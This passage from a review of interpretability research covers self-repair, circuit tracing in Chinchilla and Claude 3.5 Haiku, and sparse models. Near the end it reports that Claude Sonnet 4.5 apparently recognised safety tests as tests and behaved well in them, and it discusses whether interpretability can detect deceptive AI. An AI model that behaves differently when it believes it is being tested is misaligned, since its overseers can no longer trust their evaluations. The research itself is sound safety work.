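| Pythia 12B | 1,440 | 389 | 27% | 34 |

The responding heads are the smallest group that accounts for 90% of the positive attention response. From 410M to 12B, the number of retrieval heads quadruples while their share of all heads hardly changes, as the resource model of scaling predicts for a skill. But the test for a retrieval head is loose. A head qualifies if it attends in one of two expected ways on a modest fraction of prompts, even if it adds almost nothing to the answer.

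The number of heads that contribute to a task is a separate property from how much the model compensates when heads are removed. Suppose 100 heads each add 0.01 to a logit and none responds to the others. Removing 50 of them lowers the logit by exactly 0.5, with no repair. Suppose instead that one head adds 1 and a suppressor always cancels 70% of what that head writes. Removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, so the model appears to repair 70% of the loss, although only two components are involved.

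The responding heads in the 12B model do reduce the harm from damage. When Gupta and colleagues held the 34 heads at their undamaged outputs, harm rose by about 0.30 logits, even though the net attention response was only 0.07. They suggest that when a response involves more heads, some may change in opposite directions and partly cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

Another of their results points the same way. When they held both the responding heads and the copy-suppression heads fixed, harm in the three largest models exceeded the original deficit. In the 2.8B model it reached 1.77 logits, twice the deficit of 0.89. Other parts of the model must therefore have contributed less, probably because they depended on the retrieval heads. The deficit counts only what the ablated heads wrote directly to the output, so this knock-on damage appears in the equation as a smaller backup response.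 Larger models may repair as actively as smaller ones but sustain more knock-on damage for the same deficit.

### Other models and other kinds of damage

The OPT results support part of the pattern. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, the release of suppression compensated for less of the loss with each increase in model size from OPT 125M to 6.7B. In the largest model, suppression became slightly stronger after the damage. But both the smallest and largest OPT models showed substantial overall repair as researchers ablated more heads.

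Gupta and colleagues also damaged the retrieval heads by storing their weights at lower precision (quantization). After 4-bit quantization, the share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia 410M to 91% in Pythia 12B, and from 41% in OPT 125M to 98% in OPT 6.7B. The Pythia figures went up and down at intermediate sizes, and two of those models never reached the intended deficit. Still, quantized heads remain active, so the contrast between small and large models isn't just a result of setting heads to zero.

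Pruning half of each model's heads, while always sparing the copy-suppression heads, gave mixed results. When the pruned heads were chosen to include many of the ten strongest retrieval heads, repair stayed positive but declined with model size. When they were chosen at random, repair varied around zero with no steady trend. Pruning half the heads also removes many that could have helped with the repair, so this tests something different from targeted damage.

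How much a model repairs depends on more than its size. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the loss at its middle layers, compared with 32% for Pythia 6.9B. The two studies used different tasks and ablated different units, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the Chinchilla result shows that a model of this size can repair most of a loss.

The size comparison's main weakness is that it covers only one task, with prompts built from 30 templates. It also tests only one trained model per size, and its error bars reflect differences between prompts, not between training runs. It is good evidence that the larger Pythia models repair this circuit less, but weak evidence that repair generally declines with scale.

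### How self-repair misleads ablation studies

Ablating the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small does little harm because backup heads compensate. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and the eight backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

One method for finding backup heads ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the known circuit, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard method tested on the intact model. In eight other models, the method also found heads that completed an induction circuit better than random heads did. However, researchers must find the main circuit before they can use the method.

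Some circuits may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to represent whether something is alive, then searched again with the same method. It found no strong replacement, though the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. Components near the cut-off are the most likely to be misclassified. To reduce the distortion, Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

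Comparisons between model sizes have to count components near the cut-off. If larger models repair less, heads with the same direct contribution will look more important in them. Removing 0.5 logits of support appears harmless in Pythia 410M but lowers the final logit by 0.38 in Pythia 12B. A study that counts every head whose ablation lowers the logit by at least 0.1 could therefore find more heads in the larger model even if the heads contributed equally in both.

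Ablating the French neurons in Pythia did less damage in the larger model. This could be due to self-repair or to the computation being spread over more neurons. Nobody has yet measured whether self-repair for French weakens with model size, as it does for IOI. If it does, the wider spread becomes the more likely explanation.

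## Circuit tracing on large models

Most comparisons of circuits across model sizes use models with at most 12 billion parameters. Researchers have also traced computation in a 70-billion-parameter model and in commercial models, usually one model at a time. Such studies can show whether circuit analysis still works on a large model, but they rarely show whether circuits grow with model size.

### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

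Lieberum and colleagues were the first to test circuit analysis at this size, studying how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. To get a question right, the model has to identify the answer and find the letter that goes with it. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing. The 7B model did a little better (32%) when scored on the text of the answers, so it seems to contain some of the knowledge but lack the ability to match an answer to its letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied only the matching, which the smaller models can't do, so those models have no circuit to compare with Chinchilla's.

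The researchers took 128 prompts from six subjects that Chinchilla does well on. They calculated how much each attention head and MLP layer directly raised the logit of the right letter, relative to the average for A, B, C and D. Since the logits are a sum of contributions from the model's components, this takes only one run per prompt, even in a large model. Most effects were tiny, and 45 components supplied 80% of the positive direct effect: 32 of the model's 5,120 heads (0.6%) and 13 of its 80 MLP layers (16%).

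To test the 45 components together, the researchers ran the model on one question but replaced these components' outputs with their outputs from another question. The model then usually gave the correct letter for the other question. This shows that the 45 components carry the answer to the output, but not that they compute it. The result would be the same if thousands of earlier components had determined the letter and these 45 only passed it on.

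Lieberum and colleagues traced some of the earlier steps. "Content gatherer" heads, including the prominent one in layer 24, bring information from the text of the correct answer to the last position. "Correct letter" heads use this information to attend to the right label and copy its letter. Many MLP layers in the first half of the model seem to prepare the labels. But they didn't test every link in this account, and they left out how the model determines which answer is correct. The 45 components are therefore the last stage of a circuit whose full size is unknown.

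Even this last stage combines general and specialized components. The correct-letter heads work for any of the four letters, but other heads attend mostly to one fixed letter regardless of the answer, and most of the 13 MLP layers help mainly with one or two letters.

### What the correct-letter heads detect

Finding these components only required measuring effects on one kind of prompt. Explaining what they represent is harder, because a good explanation should also predict what they do on other prompts.

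Each head's query and key vectors have 128 dimensions. Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the average from these vectors, kept only the three dimensions along which they varied most, and found that the correct-letter heads worked as well as before. The heads therefore didn't need the other 125 dimensions for this task. This is less surprising given that the heads have only four labels to tell apart, and any four points fit into three dimensions once their average is subtracted.

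The researchers guessed that the three dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second option". As expected, changing the punctuation between the options or removing the introductory sentence made little difference. But when random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads hardly seemed to contribute. The dimensions therefore seem to represent partly an item's place in the list and partly the letters A to D.

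The researchers had found the right heads, but their description of what those heads detect was only partly correct, so this doesn't show that the computation is spread over many components.

### Replacing neurons with features

Lieberum and colleagues treated each MLP layer as one component, which hides what its neurons do. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Anthropic that breaks MLP layers down into features. The method produces an attribution graph, a map of how features influence one another as the model predicts one token of one text. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. Anthropic has not published its parameter count.

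The first step is to train a more readable substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. As in an ordinary transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

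JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and true MLP outputs and penalizes active features. Ameisen and colleagues replace the original model's MLP layers with the transcoder and call the result the replacement model.

The replacement is far from exact. In a test on an 18-layer research model, its top prediction matched the original model's for only half of the tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

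The researchers therefore build a corrected copy for each prompt. At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, as an "error node". They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalising factors at their values from the original run. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match is no evidence that the features are the right ones, because the error nodes would correct the output of any transcoder, however bad.

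### From features to a graph

With attention and normalisation frozen, one feature's effect on another is linear. A source feature $s$ contributes

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

to a target feature $t$, where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every direct route between them, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The target's total input is the sum of these contributions. If three sources contribute 4, 1 and −2, the total is 3, and the target is active if 3 is above its threshold.

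The nodes of the graph are the active features, the prompt tokens, the errors and the most likely output tokens. Each connection is one node's contribution to another. Error nodes have no incoming connections, because nothing in the graph explains where the errors come from.

Even a short prompt produces an enormous graph. The largest transcoder for Haiku has an average of 235 active features per token, so a ten-token prompt has about 2,350, with more than a million possible connections between them. To find the important ones, the researchers take the absolute value of every connection and scale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. If $P$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of any length is

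$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

For example, if one feature supplies half the input to a second feature, and the second supplies 40% of the input to the answer, the first has an influence of 0.2 on the answer by that route. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the answer, then the connections that account for about 98% of the remaining influence.

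Pruning the graph typically reduces the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of connections about 500-fold, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. Ameisen and colleagues show, for a prompt that asks for an acronym, that the number of remaining nodes depends on the threshold. Completeness here measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph rather than from error nodes and pruned nodes.

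| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |

The first 55 nodes give a completeness of 0.70, and another 181 raise it by only 0.17. A few dozen nodes therefore account for most of the completeness on this prompt, and many weaker ones each add a little.

Finally, the researchers sort related nodes into groups by hand and test the groups by suppressing or strengthening them in the original model. These tests are necessary because the corrected copy may respond to changes differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but grew less similar over the following layers.

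### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Two-digit addition is a good test case because researchers can record whether a feature is active on each of the 10,000 possible problems. Both papers trace how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=".

The graph shows several paths working in parallel. Some estimate the size of the answer. For example, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. Another path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a "lookup" feature, which promotes sums ending in 5. Together, a sum near 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95. Almost none of the features represent the complete answer until the very last layers.

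When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91, so the explanation is only approximate. Suppressing the features for the numbers' rough size left the last-digit path intact.

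The addition circuit seems to involve many components but have little redundancy, because one path estimates the sum and the other computes its last digit, so neither can replace the other.

The lookup feature also works outside arithmetic problems. When Haiku fills in the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps it predict 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the lookup feature for two numbers ending in 9, Haiku predicted 1998. So a feature that does one narrow calculation can be part of the circuits for many tasks.

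The researchers found parallel paths on almost every prompt. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku goes through an intermediate "Texas" step, as Llama 3.1 8B does. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". But the Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly.

### Haiku and a smaller model

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for both Haiku and the 18-layer research model. These are the figures for the largest one in each case:

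| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Haiku appears to use almost three times as many features per token as the smaller model, but this doesn't show that its computation is more spread out. The number of active features depends on the penalty used in training, which differed between the two models, and Haiku's transcoder also has three times as many features to choose from. Its higher error further complicates the comparison, because a transcoder as accurate as the smaller model's might need even more active features.

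The addition graphs are a better comparison. They have the same structure in both models, although the patterns are clearer in Haiku. This agrees with the finding that Pythia models of different sizes solve IOI in roughly the same way.

Lindsey and colleagues also measured how many features are active on both a paragraph and its translation, using English, French and Chinese. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers of both models, and it was larger in Haiku than in the smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. A larger model may therefore duplicate less between languages, using one shared mechanism where a smaller one needs several. But we can infer little from this overlap about how many features take part in a single prediction.

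Pruned graphs can hide some of this sharing. The researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in each of the three languages. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Similarly, the copying circuits found in Pythia appeared to differ more between prompts than the mechanism behind them did.

### Why most traces fail

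Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The graphs failed on the other prompts for several reasons, and most of the known ones have to do with the method, so the failures don't show that the computation was too spread out to follow.

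Circuit tracing freezes the attention patterns, so the graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to that position. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the label "B" in the prompt but skips the step that identified B as correct. Lieberum and colleagues partly explained the corresponding step in Chinchilla by studying the attention heads directly. A trace can therefore miss the important step even when it takes place in a few heads.

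Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of attention patterns to the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues had already outlined the idea. A head's attention score is the product of a query and a key, and each of these is approximately a sum over features. If features $i$ at the current position have activations $a_i$ and directions $d_i$, and features $j$ at an earlier position have activations $b_j$ and directions $d_j$, then

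$$\text{score} \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j \,(W_Q d_i)\cdot(W_K d_j)$$

Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the attention. The drawback is that 200 active features at each position produce 40,000 pairs for every head. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that several heads may jointly determine where the model attends. If so, some of the difficulty in analyzing attention would come from computation that really is distributed.

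Other failures come from the dictionary of features. In one test, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text of this kind. The graph doesn't show whether the original model used a few features that the transcoder lacked or a great many.

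The dictionary can also make a computation look more spread out than it is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. This is called feature splitting, and it was worse in larger transcoders. In the graph for another acronym, three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts all influence the same later features. They count as three nodes although they do the same job on that prompt.

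Cross-layer features can make computation look less distributed than it is. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but if the original model does strengthen its representation of Copenhagen layer by layer, the graph doesn't show that this computation is spread across layers. A February 2026 post on GreaterWrong argues that training encourages cross-layer transcoders to learn such unfaithful circuits.

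The graphs also leave out inactive features, which sometimes matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question that are active by default, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers need to know why these features are off. They found the features by comparing prompts about real and invented people, which required knowing what to look for.

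Long texts are also hard to trace because an attribution graph explains only one output token. A thousand-token answer would need a thousand graphs, which would get larger as the preceding text got longer. When the method worked, the researchers took one or two hours to get an overall picture from a graph. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* describes a more efficient way to build such graphs for long inputs. It also applies a related method to mistakes that models of different sizes make on realistic benchmarks, and this method was informative for only some of them.

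*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* studies the simpler question of which parts of the prompt influenced an answer that follows a long chain of written reasoning. Existing tools were very slow and tended to attribute the answer to the model's intermediate reasoning instead of the prompt. The computation in these cases is spread over many tokens, which is different from being spread over many components. A small model that writes out its reasoning would cause the same difficulty.

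The long tail of weak nodes is the best evidence in these graphs that computation really is distributed. Lindsey and colleagues report that even simple responses involve "massive complexity", and that a faithful description would need an overwhelmingly large graph. But some of the tail consists of split features, and nobody has measured how its length changes with model size. Retraining the dictionary could help show how much of the spread is real. If a better dictionary explained the same behaviour with far fewer nodes, much of the apparent spread would have come from the old one.

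### Newer models

Researchers have continued to trace circuits since these papers appeared, often in open models. Anthropic published software for this in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, hosts replications by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to a circuit that researchers already understood.

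Circuit tracing is harder to apply to larger models partly because it requires much more compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip, for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. The training time grows about 18-fold for a model 4.5 times as large, partly because the larger transcoder has more features and trains on more text.

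Much of Anthropic's recent work on its own models examines representations, without tracing how earlier components produce them. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which relays the interpretability team's announcements, lists several examples from 2026:

- *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April) identifies representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and shows that they influence its output.
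- *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May) trains Claude to describe its internal state in words.
- *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July) reports that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing.

The last of these matters most for understanding how distributed computation is. If it is right, researchers might be able to follow much of a model's explicit reasoning through a small set of representations, even if the processing behind them is widely distributed. But the result doesn't show how many components produce those representations.

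The team's shorter reports are also about features. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, use a feature's connections to later parts of the model to predict whether changing the feature will alter the model's behaviour, but they don't trace a full circuit. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe sparse autoencoders that average over a whole turn of a conversation. This averaging could make long texts easier to handle, but would lose information about individual steps.

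Google DeepMind trained SAEs for Gemma 3, and OpenAI trained them for a GPT-4-series model. These SAEs also identify features, but SAEs alone don't show how the features interact.

Anthropic has used some of these tools to check models before release. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the frontier model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says it experimented with attribution graphs from circuit tracing, SAE features, and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

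Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called Claude Mythos Preview the company's most capable model at the time. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's analysis of the model, Anthropic trained an SAE on a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find features that influenced its behaviour, such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". This method can show that a feature affected what the model did, but not how many earlier components activated that feature.

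## Whether spread-out computation can still be explained

Even a good method for finding circuits is of little use if the circuits are too large for anyone to understand. One argument that this will happen as computation spreads out has four premises about larger models: each behaviour uses more parts, the parts interact in more ways, researchers learn little from removing any single part, and there are more behaviours to explain. If all four hold, the work of explaining a model grows much faster than the model does.

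### How well the premises hold

In the Pythia models, the circuit for subject–verb agreement gained connections with each increase in size, up to 1.4 billion parameters. This is the best evidence that behaviours use more parts as models grow, but it is limited evidence about much larger models, and induction circuits did not grow steadily.

The number of possible interactions in a circuit grows faster than the number of parts. A circuit with $n$ parts has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so a circuit with ten times as many parts has about a hundred times as many pairs. Most pairs may not interact, but a researcher has to check before ignoring them.

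The premise that no single part is decisive is true of some behaviours but not others. Removing all three name mover heads from GPT-2 small barely hurts its performance on the IOI task, but in some much larger models, changing one or two neurons more than halved the preference for the right answer to true-or-false questions. The larger Pythia models also showed less self-repair in their IOI circuits than the smaller ones.

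A more capable model surely has more behaviours, and therefore more circuits to explain, even if computation doesn't spread out and each circuit stays the same size. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits chosen for their simplicity. At that pace, one person would need 40 years for 10,000 behaviours.

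### From 50 parts to 500

Suppose a researcher has found the parts of a circuit and wants to know which of them can stand in for each other. That takes ablations in pairs as well as one at a time. If $H_i$ is the harm from losing part $i$ and $H_{ij}$ the harm from losing parts $i$ and $j$ together, their interaction is

$$I_{ij} = H_{ij} - H_i - H_j$$

This is zero if the two parts contribute independently and positive if each covers for the loss of the other.

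| Parts ablated together | Tests for 50 parts | Tests for 500 parts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 500 | 10 times |
| Two | 1,225 | 124,750 | 102 times |
| Three | 19,600 | 20,708,500 | 1,057 times |

At one second per test, a computer could test every pair of parts in 20 minutes for the 50-part circuit and 35 hours for the 500-part one. Testing every triple would take about five and a half hours for the smaller circuit and 240 days for the larger one. Testing every pair is therefore practical, but testing every group soon becomes impractical as the groups get larger. A person who spent ten minutes interpreting each pair would need five weeks of full-time work for the smaller circuit and ten years for the larger one.

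Gradient methods save a lot of computing time in the initial search for a circuit. In Pythia 1.4B, which has 80,581 connections, some versions can replace at least 80,581 runs with ten or fewer passes.

Gradients help less with interactions, because an ordinary gradient estimates the effect of changing one part while the others stay as they are. Second derivatives estimate interactions, and one extra pass can estimate how one part interacts with all the others, so about 500 passes could replace the 124,750 pairwise tests of 500 parts. But derivatives describe small changes, so they can miss an interaction between two redundant parts that appears only when both are removed completely.

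In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues argue that existing methods for finding circuits rely on either inefficient search or inaccurate approximations. They instead treat the search as one optimisation problem, in which training determines which connections to keep. This avoids testing every combination, but it produces a list of connections, and someone still has to work out what they do.

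AI can increasingly do that part too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025) counts agents that carry out investigations among the field's successes. If such agents become cheap and reliable, the hours required will matter less than whether anyone can tell that the agents' explanations are correct.

### Replies to the argument

The work of understanding a circuit depends on how many parts it has, so circuits may be no easier to explain in larger models even if they take up a smaller share of the model.

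The same algorithm often recurs in models of different sizes, which can make spread-out computation easier to explain. Someone who knows how a small Pythia model solves IOI can look for heads that do the same steps in a larger one. If 500 parts fall into ten roles, there are only 45 pairs of roles to examine. Gao and colleagues suggest training a series of easily interpreted models, up to the level of GPT-3, to learn which patterns to look for in the largest models. They consider it plausible, but not established, that the largest models share these patterns.

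The number of parts also depends on the unit used to count them. Arora and colleagues got much smaller circuits by counting neurons instead of output coordinates, and parameter decomposition may shorten some descriptions further. Shorter descriptions counter the argument directly if the new units leave little of the model's behaviour unexplained.

Finally, many useful questions can be answered without identifying a whole circuit. The DeepMind team's main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, which they had computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They could learn this without knowing which components had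 produced the direction, or how many.

### Ruling out a hidden behaviour

Most of these replies fail when the aim is to show that a model will *not* do something, such as deceive its operators in rare circumstances. Finding a small circuit for a known behaviour leaves most of the model unexamined. Finding the same algorithm in models of different sizes doesn't rule out an additional mechanism in the largest one. Answering a narrower question leaves the other questions open. Better units could help, but only if they account for nearly all of the model's computation, and current dictionaries of features leave substantial errors.

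When computation is spread out, contributions that are negligible individually can have a large combined effect. Suppose an explanation omits 500 parts, each of which can shift the logit difference between two answers by 0.01. On most prompts, these shifts go in different directions and roughly cancel. If an unusual prompt makes them all go in the same direction, the difference shifts by 5, which multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by about 150.

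Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, made a similar point in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He asked whether proving that a model contains no circuit for deception would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of it. One commenter replied that someone who understood 99.9% could run only that part and discard the rest. One objection was that the supposedly understood part could still carry unnoticed information, for example in the exact values of its features, or contain a long list of heuristics whose combined effect nobody could foresee. Another commenter doubted that any explanation so far accounts for more than 20–50% of even the tiny piece of a model that it covers.

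A hidden behaviour is harder to find when its computation is spread across many parts of the model, because no single part has a large effect. But even a behaviour that depended on one neuron could go unnoticed if none of the test prompts activated that neuron. Nanda concludes that researchers should use interpretability as one source of evidence among several and accept that high reliability may be out of reach.

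### Training models to use fewer connections

Researchers can train a model so that its computation is less spread out, rather than trying to disentangle it after training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers that predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer weights as training progressed. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels (coordinates of the residual stream), which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

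To measure circuit size, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a switch for every neuron, attention channel, and read or write of a residual channel, with a penalty on the number left on. They held each switched-off part at its average value over the training data. They sought the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

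The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first MLP layer detect the opening quotation mark and its type, and one attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors. It did, both in the full sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than circuit size, because they tested the prediction on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit.

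Gao and colleagues found that removing more weights from a model of fixed total size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same shrank circuits and improved predictions. A larger network therefore doesn't have to compute in a more spread-out way. Ordinary scaling differs, though, because it adds nonzero weights along with width.

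The method becomes difficult even for models that are tiny by current standards. Gao and colleagues couldn't keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a challenge. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues don't expect to train frontier models this way. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside a small dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark, the dense model's answer changed as expected. This approach might eventually work for a narrow but important part of a large model's behaviour.

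### Do the small circuits match the model?

A small circuit helps explain a model only if the full model uses it. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result was weaker on the third.

Drori then applied the pruning method to a nonsense task in which the model had to predict "is" after a story about a boy and "when" after one about a girl. Pruning found a circuit that did this with over 95% accuracy. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the circuit that chooses between "he" and "she". The method can therefore assemble a circuit for something the model never learned to do.

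Pruning also produced wrong explanations of real abilities. In a simplified IOI task, "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" should continue with "him". The two names in the prompts used for pruning always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those prompts right, so it must have used another rule.

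Pruning can make computation look more concentrated than it is. If many nodes each push slightly towards the right answer, a few of them can be enough to produce it after the rest are pruned, because the final normalisation step scales up what remains, as it does in self-repair. When Drori held the normalising factor at its original value, the circuits had to be much larger.

Drori mostly set the omitted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to averages, so their circuits may be more faithful. A commenter on Drori's post suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which omitted nodes to restore. This would expose circuits that work only because the effects of the omitted nodes happen to cancel out.

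Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time, and a language model wrote a short rule for where in a text the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and calculated

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

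where each $L$ is the model's loss. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010 and restoring it under the rule leaves a rise of 0.002, recovery is 80%. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the damage, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule covered no more than half of the text.

On new text, about 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model and 10% in Drori's sparse model reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights still have no reliable short description. Some may serve several functions, and others may have effects too small to measure. Either would make it harder to rule out a hidden behaviour.

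Limiting the number of active neurons may take fewer resources than limiting weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with only 8 of each layer's 8,192 neurons active at a time. In 14 of 15 examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept 95% of the probability of the model's prediction, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. By their fitted formula for the loss, a model can go from 64 active neurons per layer to 8 without predicting worse if its MLP layers become about 2.3 times as wide. But they set the neurons outside the circuit to zero so, for the reasons Drori gives, their neuron counts could be too low.

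### Where researchers stand

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), the field's own list of unsolved problems, treats them as work to be done. They range from flaws in the methods to how best to apply them to practical goals. Korznikov and colleagues cite the paper for the problem that researchers rarely know the right answer, so they can't check whether a method has found it. This problem would remain even if every circuit were small. The paper's many contributors have since taken different approaches. For example, Nanda now favours partial understanding, while Bushnaq works on decomposing whole models.

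In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that opaque models are hard to use where the law requires an explanation, that their scientific predictions may bring little insight, and that nobody can judge well whether they are sentient. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. His reasons for wanting interpretability would apply whether computation was concentrated or spread out.

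The spread of computation matters much more to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott. Their AI Frontiers article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) compares AI models to the weather and the brain, where huge numbers of components interact weakly. They doubt that anyone could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough to grasp, and warn that compression would lose the unusual cases where risks often arise. They also point to more than a decade of disappointing results from mechanistic interpretability.

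The compression argument is strong against a short explanation of an entire model, but weaker against explanations of single behaviours, some of which have small circuits. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that individual components matter little because models keep much of their behaviour after losing whole layers. The pruning evidence supports this less than they suggest, since pruned models that kept their multiple-choice scores often got much worse at maths or summarising.

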